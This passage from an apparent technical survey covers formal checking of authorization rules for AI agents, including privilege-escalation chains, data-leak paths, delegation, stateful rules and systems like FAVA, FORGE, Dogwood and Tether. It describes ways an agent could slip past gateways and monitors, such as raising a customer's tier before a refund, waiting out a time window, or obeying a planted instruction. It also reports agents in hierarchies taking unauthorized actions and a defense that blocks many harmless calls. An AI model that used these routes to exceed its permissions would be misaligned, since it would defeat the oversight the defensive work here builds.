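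Their example is a policy with three statements. It allows requests from networks A and B, allows requests from organization 2, and denies requests from network B unless they come from organization 1. The summary has three findings:

- requests from network A
- requests from organization 2
- requests from network B by organization 1

There are too many possible requests to list, since IPv6 alone has 2^128 addresses. The tool therefore gives each network and organization named in the policy its own group and puts all the others together. If a policy names networks A and B and organizations 1 and 2, a request can come from A, B or another network, and from 1, 2 or another organization, which makes nine combinations. Zelkova determines that the policy allows requests in five of them. Three of those five are network A with each of the three organization groups, which a reader would rather see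 as one line.

To get the shorter summary, the tool starts with the broadest description and splits it only when necessary:

1. It takes "any network, any organization" and checks whether the policy allows a request that no narrower description would cover. There is none, so it splits the description into network A, network B, organization 1 and organization 2.
2. Network A passes the test, because the policy allows requests from there by organizations it never mentions. Organization 2 passes for a similar reason. Both become findings.
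3. Network B and organization 1 fail, so the tool splits them further. The only new combination that the existing findings don't cover is network B with organization 1, which becomes the last finding.

The findings always cover everything the policy allows, so a policy is safe if each finding is acceptable. They can also cover slightly more than the policy allows. For example, the finding "Requests from organization 2" includes requests from network B, which the policy denies.

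Backes and colleagues randomly sampled 1,387 policies in use and kept the 165 that had at least 10 possible findings. For 64% of these, the summary contained at most a fifth of the possible findings. All but one policy took less than 430 milliseconds per finding, and the exception took 2.3 seconds. They measured speed and length but did not test whether people who read the summaries notice mistakes in them.

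A summary of the shop's email rules would probably work well. If the tool counts "no domain" as a possible value, the summary has one line for mail to shop.example and another for mail with no domain. Anybody at the shop would wonder about the second line. If the tool doesn't treat a missing domain separately, the summary becomes "mail to any domain", which is too broad but even more likely to be noticed.

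Access Analyzer covers AWS resources such as storage and encryption keys, so the shop would need a similar tool for Cedar. A user chooses an account or organization as a "zone of trust", and the service reports any access allowed from outside it, even if nobody has used that access. AWS says that in the rare cases where the service can't determine whether outside access is possible, it reports the access anyway. AWS has since added reports on who inside the organization can reach selected resources and on permissions that nobody uses.

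The service considers only certain conditions, mainly ones that outsiders can't directly influence. This suits agents particularly well because an agent writes its own arguments. If a rule permits a refund when the `reason` argument is "manager approved", the agent can supply that text without any approval. A summary for an agent should ignore such conditions and list the refund as open.

### Tightening permits from access logs

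Logs of past requests can suggest which permissions nobody needs. *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with Restricter*, by Wu, Jenkins and colleagues, presents a tool that uses these logs to narrow Cedar's permits. In their example, a conference lets every committee member read every paper, but the log shows members reading only papers in their own subject area. Restricter adds the condition `principal.pcMember == resource.area`, which requires the member's area to match the paper's.

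The tool works on one permit at a time. It collects the logged requests that the permit allowed, then uses a solver to produce a few requests that the permit allows but the log doesn't contain. Next it searches a list of type-correct conditions for one that allows every collected request and refuses at least one of the solver's. It adds that condition to the permit, which can never make the permit allow more than the original, and repeats the process until a set number of searches have failed.

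To test Restricter, the researchers wrote policies for two applications, modeled on Google Classroom and the conference system HotCRP, and deliberately removed a condition from some of the permit rules. They generated 100 families of artificial data, with logs at densities from 30% to 100%. Restricter restored the missing condition in all the loosened Classroom rules and in two of the five HotCRP rules. In the other three, it removed some of the excess access and kept most of the intended access. The paper's introduction reports six successes out of eight, but the results above add up to five. The sixth may be a rule to which Restricter added a suitable condition that differed from the original.

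Restricter's main weakness is its reliance on the log. It treats every logged request that the old rules allowed as legitimate, so if an agent has already sent mail without a domain, the new rules will still allow it. They may also block a rare but necessary request that isn't in the log. Wu and colleagues therefore intend for an administrator to review each change, which is practical because the tool only adds conditions to existing rules.

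Restricter would also need an extension before it could help with R8. The paper defines a request as a principal, an action and a resource, and leaves out the context, which contains an agent's arguments. Restricter also has only limited support for comparing numbers, so refund limits would be difficult to handle.

### The cost of failing closed

A rule that refuses whenever data is missing will sometimes refuse legitimate work. AWS gives the example of a policy that lets a user start virtual machines only if they are one of three approved types. Starting a machine also requires access to a disk image, a key pair and other resources, none of which has a machine type. The condition is false for them, so the user can't start any machine. AWS fixes this with `IfExists`, which ignores the condition when the condition key is missing. That is right in this case, but somebody in a hurry could make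 the same change to a condition that protects something, which could let through requests with missing data.

A failure outside the policy rules can stop an agent completely. According to AWS, an AgentCore gateway that lacks permission to consult the policy engine denies every tool call, even those the rules permit. If this stops a shop's support agent on a busy day, the shop will want a quick fix, and the quickest is to add a broad permit or bypass the gateway. Users of Claude Code's standing rules have already shown how readily people grant wide permissions to avoid repeated interruptions.

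Strands Agents denies the call if Cedar's engine reports an evaluation error. Cedar's designers decided against this default because one faulty rule could stop a whole application. That risk is smaller if each rule's scope names its tool, because Cedar evaluates a rule's conditions only after its scope matches the request. An error in a rule for `SendEmail` therefore can't affect refunds.

A compromise between the two policies is for the gateway to deny a call when a forbid fails but ignore failed permits, which grant nothing. It can do this because Cedar's response lists the rules that failed. This blocks less work than denying on every error and still prevents a failed forbid from letting a call through. It doesn't help with the original R7, which never fails.

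How much trouble a refusal causes also depends on who can supply the missing data. If the shop's gateway refuses an email because it has no domain, the agent can add the domain and try again within seconds. But if the customer database is down and the gateway can't read anyone's tier, the agent can't fix the problem, and customers have to wait for refunds. The shop should probably still fail closed on refunds, since a late payment is easier to put right than a wrong one. There is little reason to refuse calls to a tool that only reads out opening hours.

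A trial run can reveal many unnecessary refusals. AWS recommends attaching new rules in `LOG_ONLY` mode and reviewing which requests they would have allowed or denied before enforcing them. The rules don't protect anything during the trial, so the trial belongs in a test environment or on tools that can't do much damage.

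## Finding privilege-escalation chains

A query about one request can't find the shop's escalation chain, in which a tier change unlocks a refund. A solver can prove that the gateway refuses every refund to a Bronze customer (one with neither a Gold nor a Platinum tier) while the tier stays the same. It can also show that R6 permits the agent to change the tier. To find the chain, the analysis must also model how the tier change alters the data the gateway reads for the refund.

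Cedar's schema declares that `UpdateCustomer` takes a field name and a value, but neither the schema nor the rules specify that a successful call writes the value to the customer's record. So somebody has to describe what each tool changes when a call succeeds. At the shop, `UpdateCustomer` sets the named field to the given value, and the other three tools don't change the customer's record.

### A graph of states

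A program can use these descriptions to build a graph in which each point is a state, meaning one set of values for the stored data that the rules read. For the shop, that data is just the customer's tier. The rules also read refund amounts and recipient domains, but those belong to a single call and don't affect the next one. The tier could be any text, but the rules mention only Gold and Platinum, so the program can treat every other value as Bronze, which leaves three states.

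The arrows between states are the calls that the rules permit. R6 lets the agent set the tier to anything, so there is an arrow from each state to each of the others. The refunds available in each state depend on whether the shop has corrected R3:

| Tier in the record | Refunds with R3 as written | Refunds with R3 corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | none | none |
| Gold | none | 1 to 99 dollars |
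| Platinum | 500 to 1,000 dollars | 1 to 1,000 dollars |

The search also needs an invariant, which here is that no series of calls by the agent leads to a refund the rules would refuse under the tier the shop itself assigned. Forbidding all refunds would be wrong because real Platinum customers should get them. To check the invariant, the analysis keeps the assigned tier fixed while the recorded tier changes.

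For a customer whose assigned tier is Bronze, the search goes as follows:

1. Start with the Bronze state and have the solver look for an allowed refund. There is none.
2. Add every state that one permitted call can reach, which gives Gold and Platinum.
3. Look for an allowed refund in each new state. In Platinum, R4 allows one, so the search returns the tier change and the refund as a counterexample.

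This method, called breadth-first search, finds a shortest chain first. If there were no violation, the search would stop when a round added no new states, which would rule out violations in sequences of any length. The shop's million possible ten-call sequences all pass through the same three states.

A solver can also do the whole search with one formula that has a copy of the tier for each moment. For a single update followed by a refund, the formula requires all of these to be true:

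- tier₀ = Bronze
- field ≠ email
- tier₁ = value if field = tier, and tier₁ = tier₀ otherwise
- the rules allow a refund of this amount when the tier is tier₁

The solver might return the field `tier`, the value Platinum and an amount of 600. The "otherwise" part is easy to forget, but without it the tier could change during a phone number update, and the solver would report a chain that doesn't exist. To cover longer chains, the formula needs another copy of the tier for each extra update. A formula of fixed length can't rule out longer chains, but one update is enough at the shop because it can set any tier.

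Graphs grow quickly as the rules depend on more stored data. Ten independent yes-or-no fields give 1,024 states, and 30 give over a billion. Programs that analyze large graphs therefore use formulas to describe whole groups of states instead of listing each state.

### The smallest repair

A repair has to remove enough arrows or refunds to make the violation unreachable. Deleting R4 would do that, but it would also block every legitimate Platinum refund. The best repair blocks the fewest calls that the shop wants to allow.

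Blocking only changes to Platinum works while R3 stays as written, because Gold customers get no refunds. Once the shop corrects R3, the agent can turn a Bronze customer into a Gold one and refund up to 99 dollars. The shop should therefore fix the contradictions in its rules before it chooses a repair for the chain, and run the search again afterward.

Forbidding every change to the tier works with either version of R3:

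```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"UpdateCustomer",
  resource
)
when { context.input.field == "tier" };
```

A new search from Bronze finds no transition to another state, which proves that no escalation chain starts there. This repair is the smallest, unless the database ignores capitalization, in which case R6 should list the permitted fields instead.

A simpler check avoids the graph. The shop can list the stored data its rules read, then use an ordinary query to see whether the agent may write to any of it. If not, the agent's calls can't affect its later decisions, so there are no chains of this kind. But the check also reports harmless changes, such as moving a customer down from Platinum to Bronze.

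### Chains that change no permissions

An agent can gain permissions by changing a tier, by taking on a role with broader access or by editing the rules themselves. In other chains, the permissions stay the same throughout:

| Chain | Example | What the analysis needs to include |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining permissions | the agent makes a customer Platinum, then pays a refund | which data, roles and rules each call can change |
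| Moving data | the agent reads an order, then emails its contents outside the shop | what each tool returns and where each tool can send data |
| Borrowing authority | the agent gets a billing agent to pay a refund it can't pay itself | which agents can instruct which others, and what those others may do |

A search of tiers would miss the last two chains. The email chain never changes tier, and in the billing chain the refund reaches the gateway as a permitted action by the billing agent.

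### Why no program can decide every case

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* whether a program could always find chains of permission changes. They represented permissions as a table with a row for each subject (such as a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell contains the subject's rights to the object. A command changes the table by checking whether certain rights are present and, if they are, performing a fixed list of operations, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, one command lets a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it. The "safety" question is whether any series of commands can put a particular right in a cell that didn't have it.

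Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof uses permissions to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape and owns the subject for the next square, which keeps the squares in order. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol on its square and, if the machine is at that square, the machine's state. Each move of the machine is a command that deletes some rights and adds others. When the machine moves past the last square represented so far, the command also creates a subject for the next one.

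The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine whether every machine does so, and therefore no algorithm can decide safety for every table. For at least one set of commands, this is true even when only the starting table varies.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two mistakes in the original paper, one in a proof about a restricted case and one in an argument linking two versions of the safety question. They corrected both, and the main result still holds. They also questioned the paper's definition of a leak, which includes deleting a right and then granting it again. They argue it makes more sense to ask whether a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start. That question is also undecidable.

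Restricting the commands can make the question decidable:

| Restriction | Can an algorithm decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | no |
| Nothing is ever deleted | no |
| Each command performs one operation | yes, but the general problem is NP-complete |
| Nothing new can be created | yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |
| Subjects pass on rights only by fixed "take" and "grant" rules | yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

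Harrison and colleagues admit that restricting each command to one operation is unrealistic, because a command then couldn't both create a file and record who owns it. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* dates the fast method for take and grant rules to the same year as the undecidability result. The result for systems without deletion comes from later work by Harrison and Ruzzo, which Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* summarizes.

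The shop's agent can't create tiers, tools or rules, so its graph is finite and the undecidability result doesn't affect it. The result matters more for an agent that can create cloud roles or other agents, each with its own permissions. A checker for that agent has to simplify, for example by treating all roles made from one template as the same role, or by stopping after ten steps. A checker that stops early can still find chains, but it can't prove that there are none. Harrison and colleagues similarly concluded that people who verify operating systems have to work on restricted classes or individual cases.

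### Role chains in cloud accounts

In AWS, a role is an identity with its own permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. Suppose the shop's agent can take on a deployment role, and the deployment role can take on an administrator's role. The agent can then gain control of the account in two steps, even though its own policy doesn't mention the administrator's role.

If the only steps are taking on roles, the graph is fixed, with an arrow from each role to every role it can take on. A computer can search thousands of roles very quickly. Permission to edit policies makes the problem harder, because an edit can add arrows during the search. With 30 possible edits, there are about a billion possible combinations.

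If gaining one permission never removes another, the program can use a faster method. It applies every edit the agent could make, keeps all the resulting permissions, and repeats this until nothing new appears. With 30 edits, this takes at most 30 rounds. The method wouldn't be reliable for the shop's tiers, because a customer who becomes Platinum stops being Gold.

*Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) searches for privilege-escalation chains with a model checker, a program that tests whether a finite model of a system satisfies stated properties. The method found existing misconfigurations in real AWS environments. It could also detect multi-step attacks across tens of accounts and hundreds of resources in under a minute. AWS's Zelkova, by contrast, compares policies as they currently stand and doesn't follow the steps that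 could change them.

### Several policies behind one decision

Each arrow in a graph of roles is an authorization decision that can depend on several AWS policies. These may be attached to the role, the resource or the whole organization. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking each policy separately and combining the answers can give the wrong result.

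In their example, a role called Ace in account 111 wants to read files from a storage unit called Photo in account 222. Access depends on both Ace's own policy and Photo's policy:

| Ace's policy | Photo's policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | allows account 111 | deny |
| allows reading from Photo | none | deny |
| allows reading from Photo | allows account 111 | allow |

In the last row, Ace can reach the files even though Photo's policy names account 111 and not Ace. Photo's owner has in effect trusted the account's administrator to decide who gets access, and the administrator has chosen Ace. A checker that tests Ace's request against each policy and requires both to allow it would miss this route.

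The correct formula evaluates Photo's policy twice, once for Ace and once for the account:

allowed = AcePolicy(Ace) ∧ (PhotoPolicy(Ace) ∨ PhotoPolicy(111))

An explicit denial in any of these evaluations still overrides everything else. Barnett and colleagues built a small language for writing such combinations, and their tool uses Zelkova to translate each policy.

The model gave the same result as AWS's actual engine on all of the roughly 1,500 combinations of policies and requests tested. The comparison also revealed two unusual cases that AWS's public documentation hadn't covered. In a sample of a million analyses, the median time was 182 milliseconds, and 99% finished within 349. Amazon uses the tool to list everyone who can reach its most sensitive data and to check changes to organization-wide policies before applying them.

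The model describes one decision under a given set of policies, so it can show whether Ace can take a particular step, but not what Ace could do after changing a policy. A complete search for role chains needs a model like this one to find the arrows and a graph search to follow them.

### Moving data

The shop's agent can read any order under R1, and the gap in the original R7 may let it send mail outside the shop. Together, the two calls can leak a customer's address without changing any permission. The repaired R7 prevents this.

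If the shop later allowed email to a delivery company, the problem would return in a subtler form, because the company needs some customers' addresses but not their complaint histories. A Cedar rule can examine the text of a message, but it has no record of where the model got that text. To follow data from one tool to another, the analysis needs labels for what data each tool returns and where each tool can send data.

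An analyzer can follow data through an ordinary program by reading the code that passes it from one function to the next, but an agent has no such code because the model decides what to pass on while it runs. In *How I Built a Static Analyzer for Prompt Injection*, Krishnegowda (2026) therefore assumes that the model could pass anything from any tool to any other. The scanner reports an agent that has both a tool for reading untrusted text and a tool for taking sensitive actions, unless a person has to approve the action. It works before deployment, without running the agent.

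The same assumption works for leaks, with sensitive data at one end and outside recipients at the other, but it produces many warnings. An agent with 20 tools that read sensitive data and 10 that can send data has 200 possible leaks. A solver can reduce that number by checking what the rules allow each sending tool to do. After the repair to R7, for example, `SendEmail` can't reach anyone outside the shop, so the solver removes every warning that involves it.

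Some leaks arise only when data is combined. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes a case in which two agents each read one dataset and a third combines their results. The datasets might be harmless alone but identify someone when combined. Checking the labels on individual datasets wouldn't reveal this unless someone had also labeled the combination as sensitive.

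### Following data at run time

*FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) checks data flows while the agent runs. A language model first turns the user's task into a structured list of data, actions and restrictions. Ordinary software converts the list into a graph and adds the agent's calls as they happen. Labels such as "secret" then spread along the graph from each piece of data to everything that depends on it, unless a trusted tool removes the sensitive part.

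Before each call that could have an effect, an SMT solver checks the graph against the forbidden flows. For example, to stop secrets from leaving over the network, the formula requires that no step both carries the label "secret" and has permission to send. If the required permissions would break this rule, FAVA blocks the call and shows the path the data took. It also blocks calls when the solver finds no violation but the task looks sensitive or ambiguous.

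According to the paper, FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 test cases. It blocked 631 of the 638 actions it should have blocked, but also 69 of the 163 harmless ones. Almost all the harmless actions it allowed were in two of the four test collections. In the other two, which contain most of the cases, it allowed only 3 of 72 harmless actions. FAVA made 500 correct decisions in those two collections, while a program that refused everything would have made 504.

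FAVA made no mistakes in the remaining 225 cases. In 190 of them, however, the benchmark supplied evidence of what the agent had done, and the software attached that evidence to the steps that broke the rules. Those 190 cases are a reasonable test of whether the solver enforces a rule once it has the facts, but not of whether FAVA can discover them. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the language model's reading of the task. The solver took a median of 0.845 milliseconds per check.

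Checking data flows at run time has an advantage because the graph contains what the agent actually read, whereas a check before deployment has to assume that the agent might have read everything. The shop could still look for forbidden flows before deployment by drawing every connection the rules permit. It would get more false alarms but would see the possible leaks before any customer's data was at risk.

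### Borrowing authority from another agent

Suppose the shop adds a billing agent that may refund any amount, and lets the support agent send it requests. The gateway refuses a $2,000 refund from the support agent but allows the same refund from the billing agent. In the worst case, the support agent can do everything the billing agent can, so a cautious analysis draws an arrow between them and counts both sets of permissions as the support agent's.

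One remedy is a rule that connects each refund to a person with the authority to approve it. Allowing the refund only if both agents have permission for it would be less useful, because the shop probably created the billing agent to handle refunds that the support agent can't.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, develop this idea for systems that store permissions as relationships, such as "Alice can view this folder". They add relationships for delegation, so that Alice can delegate to a planning agent, which can delegate to a document reader. They prove that if an agent has a permission on some object, then there is a person for whom all of the following hold:

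- The person has that permission on the object.
- A chain of valid delegations leads from the person to the agent.
- The agent has an active session in a scope that covers the object, such as a department or project.

They also prove that adding agents doesn't change what any person can access. Both theorems hold for every possible set of delegations, so nobody has to search through delegation chains. The proofs are done before deployment. At run time, the engine checks whether a particular delegation exists and hasn't expired. In tests on models of Google Drive and Slack with up to about 786,000 relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds.

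The theorem guarantees only that some authorized person is at the start of the chain, not necessarily the person whose task the agent is doing. If Alice and Bob both delegate to the same agent, the theorem alone doesn't rule out the agent opening Alice's file while working for Bob. The proofs also depend on assumptions about the original permissions and on every call passing through the check. Ibrahim and Li leave it to each organization to define what counts as a narrower delegation.

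### Permissions lost between agents

Agents can exceed their authority without any attack, because instructions change as one agent passes them to another. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 600 ordinary office tasks. Each task included work to do and actions the user had reserved for later approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter while having access to the tool that faxes it.

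The researchers gave the same tasks to single agents, to networks of equal agents, and to hierarchies in which supervisors divided up the work. The averages for five models were:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | about 85% | 0.4% |
| Network of equals | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Hierarchy | 97.1% | 11.7% |

Agents in hierarchies got more done but broke the user's restrictions far more often. Going from one level of supervisors to three raised the rate of unauthorized actions from 2.7% to 19.8%. When a restriction got lost, it was usually lost the first time an agent passed the task on.

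The combination of models also mattered, which testing them separately would have missed. Hierarchies made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorized actions in 1.0% of tasks, and those made up entirely of the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano did so in about 9%. When Sol supervised Nano, the rate was 24.9%. Sol often dropped the restriction when it divided up the work, and Nano workers were less cautious than Sol workers about acting on the omission.

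Xu and colleagues tested two run-time defenses. The first turned the user's original request into a policy and checked every call against it. This reduced unauthorized actions for every set of models and never lowered the completion rate by more than 4.5 percentage points. The second passed the policy from agent to agent and let each one narrow but not widen it. It eliminated unauthorized actions, but the agents narrowed the policy so much that it blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary calls. In the main tests, the software automatically approved any call that needed confirmation, so a real user might have stopped some of the remaining violations.

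The results support keeping the policy where the agents can't alter it, as a gateway does. The shop can require approval for every fax, and a solver can prove that no agent in the hierarchy can bypass that requirement. But the shop writes its rules before it knows what each user will ask for, so a restriction specific to one request, such as drafting a particular letter without sending it, still needs a check at run time.

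### Missing effects and false alarms

The weakest part of a search for chains is usually the description of what the tools do. Suppose the shop forbids changes to the tier, but R6 still lets the agent edit the spending field, and a nightly program promotes any customer whose recorded spending exceeds 5,000 dollars. If nobody has described that program, the graph has no arrow from Bronze to Platinum, and the search wrongly reports that the rules are safe. Listing the fields that R6 lets the agent edit would prevent this chain even if nobody knew about the program.

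Krishnegowda notes that the scanner classifies tools by their names and documentation, so it would miss a tool called `process` that secretly sends email. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that FAVA can miss violations when a tool has effects that FAVA doesn't observe.

A safer default is to assume that an undescribed tool can change any data the rules read and send anything anywhere. The search will then report chains through that tool until somebody describes it, which makes the missing information visible. The description can still be wrong about what the tool does.

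False alarms often come from including steps the shop trusts. A manager may promote customers to Platinum, so a graph that included the manager's actions would show a route from Bronze to a refund even after the repair to R6. Harrison and colleagues recommended removing trusted subjects before testing for leaks for the same reason. The shop should leave out promotions the manager decides on independently, but keep any that happen automatically when the agent submits a form.

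The search can raise alarms on weaker evidence than the gateway, because a false alarm before deployment takes up some of a developer's time, whereas one at run time can stop a customer's refund. The search can also find chains that a run-time monitor might miss, such as a tier change on Monday followed by a refund in a new conversation on Friday. A monitor that started a new record for each conversation would not connect the two.

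Developers can test a reported chain by replaying it against a copy of the gateway, tools and database. If the final call goes through, the chain is real. If it doesn't, a tool's description is probably wrong, and correcting it prevents the same false alarm in the next search.

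## Checking rules that depend on earlier actions

A Platinum customer asks for a 600-dollar refund in the morning and another in the afternoon. R4 permits both, because neither is over 1,000 dollars. If the shop wants to refund each customer at most 1,000 dollars a day, it should refuse the second request. But any condition on the amount alone would permit both requests or refuse both, because they are for the same amount. Lowering R4's limit doesn't enforce the daily maximum either, because the agent can still exceed it by paying more refunds of smaller amounts.

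A rule whose verdict depends on what has already happened is a stateful rule. Standard Cedar rules are stateless, which means they consider only the current request, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. Developers often combine Cedar with a separate store of facts, as *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes. The shop could keep each customer's running total in such a store and have the gateway add it to every refund request as `refundedToday`. One more rule would then set the daily limit:

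```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"ProcessRefund",
  resource
)
unless {
  context has refundedToday &&
  context.refundedToday + context.input.amount <= 1000
};
```

An ordinary query can show that this rule refuses any refund that would take the reported total above 1,000 dollars, but not that the reported total is correct, because software outside the rules keeps that total.

### Counters, completed steps and labels

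The state is everything the software must store to apply the rules. A daily limit needs a counter. A rule that allows a refund only after the agent has looked up the order needs a record of completed steps. A rule against sending customers' addresses outside the shop needs labels that mark the data as confidential and stay with it when the agent copies it.

Each kind of state a rule tracks requires decisions that a stateless rule doesn't. If a refund counter goes up when the gateway approves a refund, a refund that then fails still uses up part of the customer's limit. If it goes up only when the tool reports success, the limit depends on the tool reporting correctly. With a daily limit of 1,000 dollars, a counter that resets at midnight lets a customer receive 1,000 dollars at 11:59 p.m. and another 1,000 two minutes later. When two requests arrive together, the gateway may check both against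 a total of zero and approve both, unless it checks and updates the total in a single step.

Rules can also describe the permitted sequences directly. In *Sapien*, a policy is a pattern, and a call is allowed only if the calls so far plus the new one could begin a sequence that fits the pattern. The patterns can carry values from one step to the next, so the shop could require the refund to name the same order as the lookup. They can also contain conditions in plain English, which a language model judges while the agent runs. A solver can't predict those judgments, so a check before deployment would have to allow for either answer.

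### Searching sequences up to a limit

Model checking explores the states a system can reach. The search for the shop's escalation chain used this method, with the customer's tier as the state. For the daily limit, the state is the total refunded so far. The search starts at zero, applies every call the rules permit, and looks for a total above 1,000 dollars. Without the new rule, it finds a violation after two refunds.

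Many tools search only up to a fixed number of calls, because each extra call adds another copy of the state to the formula. Suppose the shop deleted R4 and kept R5, which limits each Platinum refund to 200 dollars, but had no rule enforcing a daily limit. Five 200-dollar refunds would total exactly 1,000 dollars, and a sixth would exceed the 1,000-dollar limit being checked. A search of up to five calls would correctly find no violation, but somebody could easily mistake that result for proof that the limit always holds.

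A bounded search misses no violations if the bound is large enough. The shortest route to a violation never repeats a state, so a system with 1,001 safe states, one for each whole-dollar total from 0 to 1,000, needs a search of at most 1,001 calls. The shop can check one customer at a time because the limit applies to each customer separately. If the rules linked two customers' totals, there would be about a million combinations to check.

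Agents can easily make more calls than a short search covers. In the Epoch AI incident described earlier, the agents averaged about 900 calls each.

### Proof by induction

Induction covers sequences of every length without searching them. For the daily limit, the proof has two parts:

1. The total is zero at the start of the day, which is within the limit.
2. If the total is within the limit before a call, it is still within the limit afterward.

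The second part is a question about a single call, so a solver can answer it. It looks for a total and an amount that satisfy

(0 ≤ total ≤ 1000) ∧ (amount ≥ 1) ∧ (total + amount ≤ 1000) ∧ (new total = total + amount) ∧ (new total > 1000)

The third and fifth conditions contradict each other, so the solver returns `unsat`. A refused refund or a call to another tool leaves the total unchanged. The limit therefore holds after any number of calls. The proof assumes that the gateway handles refunds one at a time and that every refund adds to the total.

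Induction can fail even when the rules are safe. Suppose the shop replaced the daily limit with a limit of five refunds a day, each of at most 200 dollars. The total could never exceed 1,000 dollars, but in the second part of the proof the solver might produce an impossible counterexample, such as a customer who has received 900 dollars in zero refunds. This looks like a violation because another 200 dollars would take the total to 1,100.

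No real sequence of calls leads to that starting point. The developer can exclude it by proving a stronger statement, that the total is never more than 200 dollars times the number of refunds. Each refund adds at most 200 dollars to the total and one to the count, so the statement stays true after every call. With at most five refunds, it implies that the total stays within the daily limit. Finding the right stronger statement is often the hard part of a proof by induction.

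### Four systems released in 2026

Four systems from 2026 enforce rules that depend on earlier actions, but they check different things before the agent runs.

| System | Released | Form of the rules | Before deployment | At run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | February | logical rules over a graph of past events | checks for contradictions and redundancy | checks each action against the events that may have influenced it |
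| Dogwood | August | Cedar rules with conditions on earlier events | a trial that logs decisions without enforcing them | checks each request against the session's record |
| Tether | November | rules about labels on files, network hosts and the agent's context | proofs of invariants for sequences of any length | checks the effects of each command before making them permanent |
| Greenlight | December (preview) | rules that a language model drafts from documents and logs | a search for conflicts and unapproved access | checks each tool call |

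### FORGE

FORGE first appeared as the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe how it records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, the database language on which Rego builds. Two of them might define which events carry secrets, and a third might use the result:

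```
Secret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
Secret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Secret(f).
Deny(a)   :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), Secret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is secret if it is sensitive input or depends on a secret event. Similar rules define `Tainted`, which marks anything that untrusted text may have influenced. The last rule blocks a message to an outsider if the message is tainted and secret.

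In the paper's example, an agent reads a vendor's document that contains a planted instruction, then reads an internal file, and then tries to email an outsider. FORGE blocks the email because it depends on both the document and the file. The second rule refers to itself, so it follows dependencies through any number of steps.

A graph shows which actions could have influenced a later one, not just the order in which they happened. If one agent reads a secret while an unrelated agent writes an email, a log might list the read first, but the graph has no arrow between the two actions. The graph helps less with a single agent, because anything the agent has read may have influenced its next action.

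Datalog suits run-time checks because the graph is then finite, and evaluating the rules on it always ends with one answer. Checking the rules before deployment is harder because the analysis must cover every graph that could arise, and no algorithm can compare all pairs of Datalog programs. FORGE still offers checks for contradictions and redundancy.

Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy matches what the user intends and that the recorded facts are accurate. If the second assumption is wrong, the policy can have a fail-open gap. Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so if the software fails to record that a document is untrusted, the email rule won't block the message. The same convention is safe in a rule that denies a call unless it has an approval, because the rule denies the call when the approval is missing.

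On AgentDojo, FORGE stopped attacks about as well as an existing defense that tracks information flow, and Palumbo and colleagues report that agents completed substantially more of their tasks with FORGE.

### Dogwood

Dogwood is AWS's extension of Cedar for conditions on earlier events. AWS released it in August 2026, according to McDaniel (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Beyond Authentication*. Existing Cedar rules still work, and a forbid still overrides a permit. Here is a simplified version of an example in AWS's documentation:

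```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"TransferFunds",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"GetBalance"::response {
    eventResource: resource,
    output.accountId: context.input.toAccount
  }
};
```

The rule permits a transfer if the agent looked up the destination account's balance within the past hour. The last line of the condition requires the account in the lookup's response to match the account in the new request, so looking up another account doesn't count. The policy set also needs an ordinary permit for the lookup. Without it, the gateway would refuse every lookup and the transfer rule could never apply, much like the authentication deadlock in *NOMOS*. The transfer rule restricts transfers only if no broader permit covers them.

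The policy engine keeps a record of events for each principal and session, out of the agent's reach. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (HKU SPACE, 2026), a repost of an AWS article, explains that the record can include tool calls, messages to other agents and requests to language models, provided they all go through the gateway. The record has a maximum length.

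If the shop treats each conversation as a separate session, refunds in two conversations go into different records, so a condition on one session can't enforce a daily limit across both. When an old lookup drops out of the time window, a permit that requires it no longer applies, which is safe. But a rule that forbids outside email within an hour of reading customer data also stops applying after an hour, so an agent could wait and then send the email.

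A check before deployment could treat each condition on past actions as an unknown that may be true or false. Any property it proved would hold for every possible history. But it could also raise false alarms based on impossible histories, such as one where a lookup happened within the past hour but not within the past two hours. Avoiding these false alarms requires a model of how the record of actions changes over time.

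AWS lets customers run temporal rules in `LOG_ONLY` mode before enforcing them, but a trial covers only the sequences of actions that occur during it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) notes that the public code for Dogwood is a reference interpreter not intended for production. AWS's documentation describes what the rules mean but gives no measurements of how well they stop attacks.

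### Tether

Some agents type commands into a computer's terminal. One short command can run a program that reads dozens of files and contacts several websites, and the command's text may not reveal any of this. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Google and Google DeepMind that runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system to see what it does. The system holds outgoing network requests and watches the program's calls to the operating system. It makes the changes permanent only if the rules permit everything the command did.

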